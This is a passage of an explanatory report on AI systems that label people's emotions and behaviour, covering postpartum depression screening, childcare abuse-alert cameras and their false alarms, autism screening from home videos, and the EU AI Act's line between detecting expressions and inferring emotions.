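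Questionnaires also have limits. They depend on honest answers, and the Edinburgh form doesn't ask about trauma-specific symptoms such as flashbacks, as National Geographic's *Postpartum mental health beyond depression* points out. Women's experiences of being screened also vary. For *The paradox of screening*, researchers phoned 80 rural women about a screening programme. Thirteen who thought they had been depressed said the screening had led to support or a referral, but another 13 had reservations and said it hadn't helped them talk to the nurse more easily.

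AI could in principle help detect depression in women who under-report their symptoms, but most current models aren't designed to. The MGH Center for Women's Mental Health's *Beyond the EPDS* notes that developers have usually trained them to reproduce questionnaire scores or clinicians' diagnoses. If a mother hides her depression on the questionnaire and a model detects it anyway, the detection counts as an error.

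One recent model of this kind uses the voice instead of the face. Videra Health (2026), the company that developed it, reports a study of 275 women who each gave one spoken answer on a smartphone. The model detected 84.4% of the women who scored above the threshold on the ten-question Edinburgh questionnaire, and cleared 76.9% of the rest. If 150 out of 1,000 mothers were above the threshold, it would flag about 127 of them along with 196 others, so only about four in ten of the flagged mothers would be above the threshold. That could be good enough to prompt a conversation with a nurse, but a clinic could also give mothers the questionnaire itself.

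Finding more cases helps only if someone offers care. Of the three women the Nigerian staff had identified, one received a sedative, one received counselling, and the third had no treatment recorded.

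## Cameras that look for distress and rough handling in childcare

A childcare alert system is software that analyses footage from cameras in a nursery or children's home and messages someone when it detects a listed event. Some events, such as a fall, concern only the child. Others, such as "rough handling", also concern a worker, who could lose their job or face a police investigation as a result. Developers in Singapore, Hong Kong, Hangzhou and Iowa have built such systems, but none appears to have published a test of its system's accuracy in a working nursery or children's home.

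### Why childcare providers want automatic alerts

In December 2021 the Hong Kong Society for the Protection of Children, a charity, received a report of suspected abuse at its home for children up to age three. By July 2022, police had arrested 34 staff members for allegedly abusing 40 children, according to The Star's *Hong Kong child abuse scandal* (2022). The accusations included yanking children's hair and hitting them on the head.

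The home already had cameras. Steve Vickers & Associates' *Investigation into Child Abuse* reports that consultants who reviewed the footage found more than 82 suspected incidents and graded 55 of them "red alert". The recordings were valuable evidence, but they hadn't protected the children.

Managers can watch only a small part of what cameras record. The Hong Kong Social Welfare Department's letter on camera monitoring, *優化留宿幼兒中心閉路電視監察措施* (2023), requires first-level managers at residential childcare centres to review at least an hour of footage twice a week, and a more senior manager to review another hour every fortnight. A camera that runs day and night records 168 hours a week, so two hours is about 1.2% of one camera's footage. If a worker slapped a child once that week, a manager who picked two hours at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing it.

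The government later paid for AI cameras at the home where the abuse took place. RTHK's *AI tech to scan for abuse at children's home* (2024) reports that the cameras are meant to raise an alarm when someone slaps or shakes a child, and that the minister expected them to be in use from June 2025.

Small children often can't report abuse, which makes it hard to prove. The University of Iowa (2025) mentions the thousands of child abuse cases that Iowa deems unsubstantiated every year as background to its camera project. "Unsubstantiated" means that investigators didn't find enough evidence, so the allegation may still be true. A recording could settle some of these cases, either by implicating a worker or by clearing one.

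### Which labels trigger an alert

Ailytics, a company that markets to preschools in Singapore, sells a product called ChildSafe Vision. A University of Hong Kong laboratory licensed its system to a spin-off company, and by 2023 several organisations had installed a pilot version, including the charity in the abuse scandal. A children's home in Hangzhou, in eastern China, launched its own system in 2026. The University of Iowa's iCare is a prototype, and so is Kid-AID, which Hong Kong school students entered in a 2023 science competition.

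| System | Labels that trigger an alert | Visible cues | Accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChildSafe Vision | "Distress", "rough handling", falls, child without an adult | Isolation, stillness and posture for distress; pose and behaviour for rough handling | None known |
| University of Hong Kong system | Shaking, hitting and other "abnormal" actions | Positions of the head and joints | None known |
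| Hangzhou system | Falls, climbing, scuffles, restless sleep and others | Body movement and location | None known |
| iCare | Violence, such as a kick or slap | Speed and movement of the limbs | None known |
| Kid-AID | "Violence" | Patterns learned from labelled clips | 96.3% of 3,000 videos, origin not stated |

Ailytics' product page for ChildSafe Vision, *Real-time AI protection for every child in your care*, lists isolation, prolonged stillness and body language as the cues for "distress", rather than crying. These cues might catch a frightened child who has gone quiet, whom a cry detector would miss. They might also flag a child asleep in a corner or absorbed in a picture book. The page is vaguer about "rough handling", which it puts under possible falls and "concerning interactions". Reviewers receive a clip, a summary and a confidence level, but without a published test, nobody outside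 the company can check whether alerts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

The Hong Kong system began as a program that monitored swimmers for signs of drowning. According to HKU Bulletin's *Spotting Abnormalities, Saving Lives* (2023), the software locates points such as the head, elbows and knees, then classifies the person's posture and actions from how those points are arranged. Wilton Fok, who directs the laboratory, says it can predict risks such as a child "being frightened, or violence occurring". Violence is at least partly visible in the movement of two bodies, but "frightened" labels an emotion, and joint positions provide even less evidence of that than a face does. Fok calls the system effective but gives no figures.

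HKU also says in an announcement that seven or eight frames of video, about a quarter of a second, are enough to raise an alarm. That is fast enough to catch a slap, but a clip that short cannot show whether a worker who grabbed a child's arm was angry or was keeping the child away from a hot drink.

iCare uses limb movements and ignores faces and voices, so it needs no emotion labels at all. The Corridor Business Journal's *Can AI detect abuse?* reports that its developers, Aislinn Conrad and Karim Abdel-Malek, wanted volunteers to act out movements so that the software could learn to tell a punch from a kick, a pinch from a slap and playing from fighting. The last distinction requires much more inference than the others, because two children can make the same movements in a game and in a fight. Acting is the only ethical way to film most of this, but it has the same weakness as posed facial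 expressions: a performed slap may not look like a real one. The developers hoped to have the camera on sale by 2026. They also hope it will one day predict violence before it happens, according to Axios' *How AI could help prevent violence against seniors, kids* (2024), which would mean raising an alert about someone who hadn't yet done anything.

Kid-AID is the only one of the five with a published figure. *Kid-AID* (2023), a student entry in the Hong Kong Student Science Project Competition, describes training the program on 250 violent and 250 non-violent clips from a collection of 2,000, mostly from YouTube. The violent clips show fights, and the non-violent ones show activities such as sports, eating and walking. Nothing in the description suggests that the training clips included nappy changes or workers lifting struggling toddlers, the movements the program would most need to tell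 apart from violence.

The students report that Kid-AID classified 2,888 of 3,000 test videos correctly. The whole collection contains fewer than 3,000 videos, so at least some came from elsewhere, or the students counted something other than separate videos. They don't report missed violence and false alarms separately. They say they would rather have more false alarms than let abuse go unnoticed, whereas Children Infobank's *Hong Kong Teen Develops AI Tool to Help Detect Abuse* credits the prototype with reducing false alarms.

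### Labels for the child's own movements

The Hangzhou system mostly labels what the child is doing. *暖心 AI日夜守护“星星的孩子”* (Chen, Wen and Ni, 2026), a newspaper report on the home, lists climbing, falls and contact with dangerous objects among the daytime alerts, and snoring and getting out of bed among the night-time alerts. The system sends each alert to the smartwatch of the carer responsible for that area.

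The supplier's technical director told Chen and colleagues about a child who had fallen during the day and hadn't mentioned it to anyone. At 12.46 that night the system flagged the child's restless sleep, and staff found that the child's head hurt and arranged treatment. The label didn't identify the cause, so the carer had to find it. One success described by the supplier doesn't show how often the watches buzz for a child who is just a light sleeper.

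In bedrooms and bathrooms, the system keeps only 70 points that represent the body, not the original images. This protects the children's privacy, but it could leave a worker without a defence if an alert there led to a complaint, because there would be no picture of what the worker had been doing.

The system also keeps a file on each child's face, behaviour and emotions. Chen and colleagues don't explain what the emotional part contains.

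### What Singapore asks of vendors

Singapore has required cameras in all preschools since July 2024. IMDA's *Video Analytics for Preschool Safety*, a government checklist for companies that want approval for their software, lists alerts for "rough handling of children" and for emotional or body-language cues of distress among its preferred features. Vendors must provide an outside security test from the past year and a dashboard with at least four charts, but the checklist doesn't require them to report how often the alerts are right.

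Canon's *Strengthen safety in early childhood education with CCTV surveillance solutions* advertises public grants of up to 50% for Singapore customers who buy its preschool alert product. A requirement to report false alarms per camera per day, measured in a real preschool, would probably help these customers more than another chart.

### How a label for a child becomes an accusation against a worker

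An alert that a child is in "distress" comes with a time, a place and a clip. The clip usually shows an adult or the absence of one, and a manager can check the staff rota to see who was on duty. After a few weeks, the manager could sort the "distress" alerts by shift and find that one worker has twice as many as the others. That count seems to rate the worker, although the software never labelled them. The worker may be unkind, look after the youngest children, or work the morning shift, when parents say goodbye.

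ChildSafe Vision can export incidents with a chain-of-custody record, a log that investigators use to show that nobody has tampered with evidence. This makes sense if the clip shows someone hitting a child, but if it only shows a child sitting very still, the formal record makes an uncertain label look more like evidence of wrongdoing.

Some products put the judgement in the label. Arcadian AI's *Daycare Safety + Staff Management With Policy-Based Video AI (Working Hours)* presents figures from a Montessori daycare for one week in February 2026, in which the largest category, at 41%, was "Supervision Protocol Lapses". One supervision rule the company proposes applies when children are present and no caregiver has been visible for a set number of seconds. Calling that event a "lapse" implies that somebody broke a rule, while "no adult visible for 30 seconds" would leave open whether the adult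 was just behind a cupboard door.

Arcadian AI says its software reduced 56,715 motion alerts that week to 268 "Important" ones, about 38 a day. The company offers this as proof that the product works, but it doesn't say how many of the 268 were real problems or how many real problems the software filtered out.

How much an alert resembles an accusation also depends on who receives it. A buzz on a carer's watch is a request to check on a child. iCare would notify the camera's owner or the police, and a message to the police is already an allegation. Kid-AID is meant to alert someone outside the centre, for the good reason that the supervisor might be the abuser, and alerting an abuser could do more harm than sending no alert.

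Singapore's preschool regulator, ECDA, uses AI to look for "potential child mismanagement" in footage. Its *5 Common Questions About CCTV Cameras in Preschools* says that investigators also take statements, inspect the site and read relevant documents. ECDA investigated 227 suspected cases in 2024, up from 169 in 2023. Shafeeq (2025), in *Reports of suspected abuse of kids in pre-schools rise in 2024*, attributes most of the rise to greater vigilance and the availability of video. The figures count investigations, so they don't show how much of the increase was abuse that would once have gone unnoticed and how much was innocent workers coming under suspicion.

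### Why most abuse alerts would be false

Abuse is much rarer than crying, so false alarms are an even bigger problem for an abuse detector than for a cry detector. In this invented example, one clip in 10,000 shows abuse. The software detects 90% of the abusive clips and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over a million clips, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
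| Abuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No abuse | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All clips | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

share of alerts that are true = 90 / 10,089 = 0.9%

The software classifies 99% of clips correctly, a better score than Kid-AID's, but only about one alert in 112 is true. With ten-second clips, a camera running ten hours a day would raise about 36 false alarms. For half the alerts to be true, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent clip in 11,000.

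The same figures also support using the software. A manager who watched every flagged clip would see 90% of the abuse by viewing about 1% of the footage, while one who watched a random 1% would see about 1% of the abuse. The alerts are therefore useful for choosing which ten-second clips to watch, but they are very poor grounds for suspecting the person in them.

Repeated alerts about one worker can also mislead, because software tends to repeat the same mistake. Someone who often swings toddlers onto a changing table could trigger a false alarm every time, and ten alerts for that movement would be no better evidence of rough handling than one. If false alarms were random, a worker with ten alerts in a week would deserve a closer look.

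### A year of false alarms in aged care

The best available field evidence comes from care for older people. SA Health, the South Australian health service, tested AI cameras at two residential sites from March 2021 to March 2022 and hired the consultancy PwC to evaluate the results. The software monitored audio and video for four kinds of event, including falls and screams.

According to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*, managers had expected about ten false alerts a day and got roughly three times as many. A high percentage came from workers crouching to help a resident move, which the software labelled as a kind of fall. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* quotes the evaluators, who explained that the software detected the movements and sounds it was looking for but couldn't reliably tell them from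 similar ones in ordinary care. A nursery could easily have the same problem, because childcare workers spend much of the day crouching, lifting and holding.

In the last months of the trial, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and they ignored at least one for a resident who had fallen. The 12,000 alerts in the official count, given in the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022), are those that staff hadn't verified as true events, so a few may have been real incidents that nobody checked.

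Most residents in the trial didn't mind the false alerts, and some found the extra attention comforting. PwC didn't assess the technology itself, and thought more testing beforehand might have helped. The false "fall" alerts wasted workers' time but didn't suggest that they had hurt anyone. If the software had labelled the same crouching movement "rough handling", thousands of those alerts would have cast suspicion on staff for doing their jobs.

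### "Child crying for five minutes" and "possible abuse"

Suppose a one-year-old on their second day at nursery wails while a worker walks up and down holding them. The software could send the manager either of two messages.

The message "Child crying for five minutes" describes something the manager can confirm by listening. The manager might offer to take over, or ring the parents to ask what usually helps. The message doesn't mention the worker, so the worker has nothing to explain.

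The label "possible abuse" makes the manager suspicious before they enter the room, and the only suspect is the person holding the child. Even if the clip shows immediately that the worker did nothing wrong, the phrase may stay in the incident log beside their name. The word "possible" does little to protect the worker, because people may take it to mean a fair chance of abuse, when under the invented figures above the chance would be less than 1%.

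The crying alert would go off constantly in a room of babies, and cry detectors already make many mistakes in noisy homes. It would also miss a child who cried for only a minute after a slap. The words "for five minutes" can suggest that nobody came, so a fair message would add whether an adult was with the child.

For violence, developers could name the action and the time, as in "adult's hand may have struck child's arm, 10.42". This label is as serious as "possible abuse", but the manager knows what to look for and can reject the label if the clip shows the worker catching a falling child. The Hong Kong system's labels for shaking and hitting are closer to this approach than Kid-AID's single label of "violence". In the European Union, the choice of label can also affect whether a system is legal.

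None of the developers reports having tested different wordings on managers.

### How cameras affect staff

Some Chinese kindergartens now let parents watch live footage on their phones. The Asia Business Daily's *Refreshing Your Smartphone 10 Times in 30 Minutes... Is This Right?* describes the resulting argument between parents and teachers in June 2026. Yang Yan, a teacher in Jiangsu Province, recalled a child who fell out of bed at naptime and hurt an arm. Because she knew parents might be watching, she froze: "I couldn't even frown or raise my voice." She felt she was using energy on "acting" that should have gone into teaching.

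People watched the footage in this account without AI alerts, and a few teachers' experiences can't show how common the feeling is. But an alert system that looked for anger or distress would give staff a stronger reason to control their faces and voices. A worker might then look calm on camera whatever was happening, as a mother might hide her depression behind a smile, and might say "stop" pleasantly to a child who needed to hear it firmly.

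Cameras also helped in one case in the article. A mother noticed that her child's lips were red and suspected bullying. She checked the footage, found nothing suspicious and later learned that a wet wipe had caused the redness. Without the video, she might have gone on suspecting someone.

The Hong Kong scandal suggests that camera alerts could also lead workers to restrict children's movement. HKSPC's *獨立檢討委員會就「童樂居事件」完成首階段報告*, the charity's statement on the independent review, says that staff turnover was very high and supervision lax. It also says that workers used rough methods to stop children from exploring and moving about, because they wanted to reduce the risk of injuries. An alert for every climb or fall could add to that pressure if managers counted each one against the worker on duty, since the safest way to avoid alerts would be to keep the children still.

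Conrad has doubts about the kind of camera she is helping to develop. In *Protecting the vulnerable, or automating harm?* (The Conversation, 2025), she writes that monitoring systems in classrooms often misclassify laughing, coughing or roughhousing as aggression, and that this has sometimes led staff to intervene or discipline pupils. She wants people to have a say in whether and how they are monitored, and human judgement to be used alongside the software.

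No published account of these childcare systems describes a worker wrongly accused after an automated alert, whereas the abuse in Hong Kong is documented and led to prison sentences. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that wrongful accusations don't happen, because the systems are new and an employer has little reason to publicise an investigation that cleared someone.

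## Labels for autistic children's behaviour in home videos

Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that affects how people communicate, relate to others and respond to sights and sounds. Leo Kanner, a psychiatrist in Baltimore, described it in 1943 in a paper on 11 children. Kanner believed it was present from birth, but he also wrote that few of the parents were warm-hearted. In 1949 he compared the children's upbringing to life in "refrigerators which did not defrost".

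The idea that cold parents cause autism became known as the refrigerator mother theory. Its most famous defender was Bruno Bettelheim, who ran a residential school for troubled children at the University of Chicago. *The Empty Fortress* (1967), his book, argued that children became autistic because their parents wished they didn't exist. Clinicians who believed this treated mothers with psychotherapy, and some recommended separating children from their families. Mothers who already had little help with a disabled child were also blamed for the child's condition.

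Bernard Rimland, a psychologist with an autistic son, argued in 1964 that autism has a biological cause, and Kanner told a meeting of parents in 1969 that he cleared them of blame. In 1977 Susan Folstein and Michael Rutter published a study of 21 pairs of twins in which at least one twin was autistic. Both twins were autistic in four of the 11 identical pairs and in none of the ten non-identical pairs, which suggested a genetic cause. Much larger studies have since confirmed a strong genetic influence, and mainstream researchers have abandoned the theory that parents cause autism.

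Kanner may still have described some of the parents accurately. A parent whose child rarely looks or smiles back may gradually smile less, and a clinician who meets them later could mistake this effect of the child's behaviour for its cause. A program that labels home videos works from only a few minutes of the same sort of scene.

### Why researchers want to screen from home videos

Families often wait years for a diagnosis. Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, report that one in 31 US children is autistic and that the median age at diagnosis is over four, at least two years after observers can detect the first reliable signs. Azizian, Honarmand and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, put the average age at about five, and at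 eight or later in underserved groups.

The assessment causes part of the delay in diagnosis. Tariq, Daniels and colleagues (2018), in *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video*, note that standard methods cover 20 to 100 behaviours and take several hours. A phone video costs a family almost nothing, and a program could use such videos to decide which children should see a specialist first. This is a strong reason to build such tools, though the three 2026 studies below measured accuracy and didn't test whether children got a diagnosis sooner.

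### Emotion labels in a game of charades

Rasool and Washington (2026) used facial emotion labels to tell autistic children from neurotypical children (those without autism or a similar condition) in 100 videos, half from each group. A model assigned one of seven emotion labels to each sampled frame. If the model's confidence was low or it couldn't produce a label, vetted crowd workers labelled the frame instead.

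The measure was AUC, the area under the ROC curve. If each autistic child is paired with each neurotypical one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the autistic child scores higher. There were 2,500 pairs, and guessing would put about 1,250 in the right order. With the model's labels alone, the AUC was 0.54, or about 1,350 pairs. With human replacements, it was 0.76, or about 1,900 pairs.

Some frames had no label until a person supplied one, so part of this large gain may come from filling those gaps. The gain therefore doesn't show that people are better at reading children's feelings, and Rasool and Washington say they didn't isolate the effect of the human labels. At the strictest setting, people labelled 597 of 1,000 frames, and the system still missed about a third of the autistic children.

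The videos came from GuessWhat, a therapeutic phone game that Washington, Kalantarian and colleagues describe in *Improved Digital Therapy for Developmental Pediatrics Using Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A parent holds the phone against their forehead with the screen facing the child, who acts out whatever appears on it. A "sad" face may therefore be acted, and the useful signal may be how the child acts out the prompt.

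The game also influenced labels directly. When annotators disagreed about a frame in the 2022 project, the researchers used the game's prompt as the label if at least one annotator had chosen it. A child prompted to look sad could therefore get the label "sad" even if most annotators saw something else. Models already struggle to classify emotions in children's spontaneous facial expressions, so a stored "sad" label from this kind of system would be weak evidence about a child's life at home.

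### Thirty scores from a short video

Honarmand and colleagues used labels closer to a clinician's checklist. They further trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google vision-language model, on 400 videos that clinicians had scored on 30 items, such as joint attention, imitation and enjoyment with others. Most items run from 0 to 3. On a similar scale in the 2025 study by Azizian and colleagues, 0 meant typical behaviour and 3 meant significant differences from typical development. An annotator has to know what is typical at the child's age to apply the scale.

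The researchers tested the model on 99 other children, 49 of them autistic. The extra training raised its average agreement with clinicians from 0.40 to 0.56 on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The study's title calls this "clinician-grade", although 0.56 is just below 0.60, which the researchers cite as the usual mark of substantial agreement. The description is still defensible, because human raters in the 2025 study agreed with one another at only about 0.58 to 0.60.

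When asked directly for a diagnosis, the trained model identified 31 of the 49 autistic children, up from 16 before training. It misclassified ten of the 50 neurotypical children as autistic, up from six. A separate classifier that used the 30 scores did better, with 77% accuracy and an AUC of 0.86.

The test included only autistic and neurotypical children, although 117 of the 400 training videos showed children who were neither. A clinic also has to distinguish autism from conditions such as language delay. The test was easier because it didn't require this, so the results don't show how well the model would do it.

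The source of the videos also partly predicted the diagnosis. A rule that labelled every child in the mainly GuessWhat group autistic and every other child neurotypical would have been right 61 times out of 99. The trained model's direct diagnosis was right 71 times.

The checklist has an option for behaviour that nobody could observe in the clip. In the 2025 study, the researchers told the models to give their best assessment even when a behaviour hadn't clearly occurred. Some items are still very hard to judge from a video of about 90 seconds. One is empathy, and the researchers couldn't compare the model's scores for it before and after training because the original model gave too few usable ones.

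### A table of events and a fixed sum

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, don't let the model make the diagnosis. Their system works in three steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches the video and lists events with times, a short description and a label from a fixed glossary. It also lists typical behaviour, such as pointing to share something.
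2. A second model reads the list and the child's age, but never sees the video. It can reduce the weight of an event that is common at that age, but can't delete it.
3. A formula adds up the evidence and puts the child in a low-, intermediate- or high-risk category.

The formula gives each kind of behaviour a weight:

weight = ln(share of autistic children who show it / share of other children who show it)

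For "stereotyped motor movements", which include hand flapping, the researchers assumed shares of 88% and 14%, which gives a weight of 1.84. A child is flagged at a total of 1.5 and classed as high risk at 1.8. One clear episode of flapping is therefore enough for "high risk", unless the age check cuts its weight to a quarter.

The 14% may be too low. One of the studies it was based on found that 25% to 63% of typically developing children up to 30 months old showed at least one restricted or repetitive behaviour. That range includes behaviours other than flapping. But if even 25% of non-autistic children flapped, the weight would fall to about 1.26, and a single episode would no longer be enough to flag a child.

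The system had an AUC of 0.851 on 43 clips of free play, 12 of which showed autistic children. In each run it wrongly flagged one or two of the other 31. But it found 64% of the autistic children on average, and it missed the same three every time because the first model had listed almost nothing for them.

With so few autistic children, the true AUC could plausibly be as low as 0.72. The researchers also chose the cut-offs using the same clips. Even with the fixed formula, eight of the 43 clips switched between "flagged" and "not flagged" over three runs.

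Li and colleagues intend the system for children whose parents have already reported signs of autism on a questionnaire. In their sample, about eight in ten of the children it flagged were autistic. If it performed equally well on all US children, one in 31 of whom is autistic, fewer than three in ten of the children it flagged would be autistic.

### How a parent's behaviour affects a child's label

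Some labels in the evidence system depend on what an adult does. The model may record "impaired social reciprocity" only if an adult tries to get the child's attention, for example by calling their name, and the child doesn't respond. The table has to include the attempt, as in "name called twice, child did not turn".

This rule protects a child with a quiet parent, because the system can't count a failure to respond when the parent says nothing. It also means two similar children can get different results. A parent who calls a child's name ten times creates ten chances for a missed response, while a parent who has learned that calling doesn't work may not call at all. The formula limits this effect by counting each kind of behaviour only once.

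Reciprocity involves two people, but a label of impaired reciprocity attributes the impairment to the child, whereas the refrigerator mother theory blamed the parent. A description such as "Child did not turn when father called twice" leaves open whether the child was absorbed in a toy, hadn't heard, or finds it hard to respond to people.

The glossary's example of unusual sensitivity to sensations is a child who covers their ears and cries at common sounds, so a crying child could also get this label. The label could stop someone from blaming a parent when a child wails whenever the vacuum cleaner starts, but it could also lead them to overlook an ear infection.

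### Several names for the same movement

The Self-Stimulatory Behaviours Dataset shows how much researchers' wording can vary. In *Self-Stimulatory Behaviours in the Wild for Autism Diagnosis*, Rajagopalan, Dhall and Goecke (2013) collected 75 videos, averaging 90 seconds, that parents and other caregivers posted online, and sorted the videos into arm flapping, head banging and spinning. Self-stimulatory behaviour, or stimming, means repeated movements or sounds that a person may use to calm down, concentrate or express excitement.

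The three labels are plain descriptions, but the text around them is not neutral. The paper's summary introduces autism as a set of "deficits in cognitive skills, social and communicative behaviours". A later study of the flapping videos uses the word "abnormal" in its title, *Classification of Abnormal Hand Movement for Aiding in Autism Detection* (2021). *Language-Assisted Deep Learning for Autistic Behaviors Recognition* (2022) explains arm flapping as something autistic children do when they "cannot normally communicate" or have excess energy. Nobody can see either cause in the movement alone. *Evaluating the Effect of Frame Rate in Sequence-Based Classification* (2026) calls the movements "idiosyncrasies" in its title. A similar collection of YouTube clips, described in *Towards Automatic Screening of Typical and Atypical Behaviors in Children With Autism* (2019), has only two labels,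 "atypical" (35 clips) and "typical" (33 clips).

| Term | What an annotator has to decide | What it can imply about the caregiver |
|---|---|---|
| "Arm flapping" | Whether the arms move up and down repeatedly | Nothing by itself |
| "Stereotypy" | Whether the movement is repetitive, fixed in form and apparently purposeless | Little, though it may discourage people from asking what the movement is for |
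| "Problem behaviour" | Whether the behaviour harms or bothers someone | That somebody should have stopped it |
| "Deficit" | What a child of this age should do, and whether this child falls short | That something is missing, perhaps from the child's upbringing |

Even the label "arm flapping" can mislead if a model has no label for other behaviour. If its only labels were arm flapping, head banging and spinning, it would have to assign one of them to a clip of a child waving goodbye. *Introducing SSBD+ Dataset with a Convolutional Pipeline for detecting Self-Stimulatory Behaviours* (2023) added a "no-class" label for clips that show none of these movements, which a program needs to run on ordinary home video.

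Consent is a separate problem. *Evaluating the Effect of Frame Rate in Sequence-Based Classification* states that parents had agreed to post the videos and that no ethics-board review was required. But a parent who shares a video to find other families hasn't necessarily agreed to let strangers label their child "abnormal". By 2022, one research team could find only 59 of the 75 videos online.

### What autistic people say about the labels

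Autistic adults often describe stimming as useful or enjoyable. In *Towards Safe Self-Stimulatory Behaviors in Autistic Children*, Khan and Foroosh review studies in which adults called it calming, comforting and joyful, and said that suppressing it caused more stress. One adult compared stopping to "holding back something you need to say". These adults could explain their experience in words, so they may not represent autistic people who can't. They are still better placed than an annotator to say whether a movement has a purpose.

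The review led Khan and Foroosh to relabel clips from this dataset and four later ones as "helpful" (527 clips) or "harmful" (204), so that a program could alert caregivers to harmful behaviour. Head banging can injure a child, and a parent in another room would want to know about it. Calling hand flapping "helpful" may encourage parents to leave it alone.

The label "harmful" also implies that the caregiver has a duty to act, and Khan and Foroosh write that the caregiver "must immediately intervene". A log of "harmful" alerts could make a parent look negligent, particularly if many were wrong. The best model they tested was right 56% of the time, whereas labelling every clip "helpful" would have been right 72% of the time.

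Some researchers object to deficit language more generally. In 2021 Kristen Bottema-Beutel and four colleagues, including the autistic researcher Steven Kapp, advised autism researchers to replace "problem behaviour" with a specific description of what the person did. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argues that when autistic and non-autistic people fail to communicate, the problem is mutual, because each group finds the other hard to read. On this view, anyone who uses the label "impaired social reciprocity" is blaming one person for a shared difficulty.

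Evidence that a label changes attitudes is weaker than these objections might suggest. In a 2015 experiment by Jeneva Ohan and colleagues, 465 adults read about a child with a diagnosis of Asperger's disorder, autistic spectrum disorder, or no stated diagnosis. The label did not clearly affect stigma, but adults who saw either diagnosis were more willing to seek help and more confident that treatment would work.

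The experiment compared names for a diagnosis, so it can't show what happens when a report uses "deficit" instead of "arm flapping". None of the video-screening studies tested that either. Deficit labels in these datasets are feared to cause harm, but this hasn't been shown, whereas the harm from blaming mothers is well documented.

### Why families and clinicians need diagnostic terms

The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines autism partly by "deficits" in social communication and includes "stereotyped" movements among its criteria. Clinicians must show that a child meets these criteria, and schools and insurers often ask for a diagnosis before they pay for support. Writing only "flaps arms when excited" in a report may be kinder, but it could leave a family without help.

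Some parents also need strong words to describe their situation. Alison Singer, who heads the Autism Science Foundation and has an autistic daughter, and three colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should keep terms such as "severe" and "challenging behaviour". They worry that gentler language would hide the needs of people who require constant care. A parent whose child has broken windows or bitten through skin might find the word "idiosyncrasy" insulting.

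A diagnosis can also reduce blame. A mother whose relatives think she has spoiled her son can tell them that he is autistic and that restaurant noise hurts him. For her, the medical term may reduce stigma more than a neutral description of a child screaming under a table.

### Whether describing the movement is enough

The movement of hand flapping alone seems to be a poor guide to autism in very young children. Stenum, Eiler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Repetitive Hand Flapping Kinematics in Autistic and Non-Autistic Toddlers*, measured 81 episodes of hand flapping in 28 toddlers aged 13 to 16 months playing with bubbles. Half later received an autism diagnosis. The two groups flapped at about the same speed. The autistic toddlers made larger movements when the researchers compared individual episodes, but not when they compared each child's average.

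Stenum and colleagues think averaging may hide a real difference. A few children who flapped often may also have strongly influenced the first result. With 14 children in each group, the study is too small to tell which explanation is right. But non-autistic toddlers in the study flapped too, so "arm flapping" on its own shouldn't suggest autism to a parent.

A useful description therefore has to include the child's age, how often the movement happens and what was going on at the time, as well as the movement itself. Giving every child the same task helps establish what was going on. *Automated AI based identification of autism spectrum disorder from home videos* (2025) describes a South Korean system for 510 children, whose parents filmed them responding to their name, imitating an action and playing with a ball. Li and colleagues report that its AUC was 0.83, falling to 0.73 on outside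 data. *How AI could make autism screening more accessible* (Pappas, 2026) describes a newer system that measures how well a child copies body movements from a video. The label "copied four of ten movements" is easier to check than "poor imitation", and it does not describe how the parent behaves at home.

Screening also has to turn descriptions into a decision, but the evidence system shows that this doesn't require judgemental words. Its formula uses only the type of behaviour and how certain the observation is. If the developers renamed "impaired social reciprocity" as "did not respond when an adult called or offered something" after the model had filled in the table, every child's score would stay the same. Changing the wording in the model's instructions might change which behaviours it detects, so the developers would have to test that separately.

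Parents could then receive the plain description and the reason for a referral, and the clinician who examines the child would decide whether the diagnostic terms apply.

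## European law's line between a smile and happiness

European Union law can treat software that labels nursery children "sad" very differently from software that labels them "crying". The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, and classes other emotion recognition as high-risk. Neither rule covers software that only detects an expression.

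The fullest guide to the ban is the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so it could reject any of the Commission's examples.

### How the Act defines emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data includes measurements of the face, voice, posture, movement and how someone types. It doesn't include the content of written text, so a program that judges an article's tone from its words isn't emotion recognition.

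Recital 18, part of the explanatory introduction to the EU's AI Act, lists happiness, sadness, anger and shame among its examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects a driver falling asleep is not emotion recognition. It also excludes the detection of "readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", such as a frown, a smile or a raised voice, unless they "are used for identifying or inferring emotions".

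The European Commission uses smiling to illustrate the second exclusion. A broadcaster can count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera without using emotion recognition, but software that concludes a person is happy is emotion recognition. So is software that infers from a frown, or from the lack of a smile, that an employee is angry with customers, even if it labels the result an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

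The legal line is close to the distinction between behaviour labels and emotion-category labels, but it doesn't always depend on how much inference a label requires. "In pain" and "tired" require more inference than "crying", yet recital 18 excludes both as physical states. "Hungry" probably belongs with them, though the recital doesn't mention it. A baby monitor that labels hunger as the cause of a cry may therefore avoid the emotion rules, even though software does little better than chance at telling hungry cries from others.

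Most caregiver-quality labels also fall outside these rules, because terms such as "unresponsive" and "rough handling" are judgements of someone's conduct and don't name an emotion. They can still do an adult more harm than the label "sad". The Act separately classes some AI for managing workers as high-risk, which could include a system that a nursery uses to assess its staff.

### The ban and its exceptions

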